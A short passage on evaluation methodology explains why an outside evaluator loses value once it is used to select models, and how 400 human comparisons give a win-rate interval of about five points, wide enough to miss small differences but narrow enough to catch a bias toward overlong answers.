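An outside evaluator is most informative when nobody has used it in training or to choose checkpoints or settings. Once a lab uses it to select policies, it becomes another target for optimisation. Human comparisons are the most direct check on its accuracy. With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval for a win rate is about ±5 points. That is narrow enough to detect an evaluator that gives higher scores to badly overlong answers, but too wide to settle a difference of one or two points between methods.
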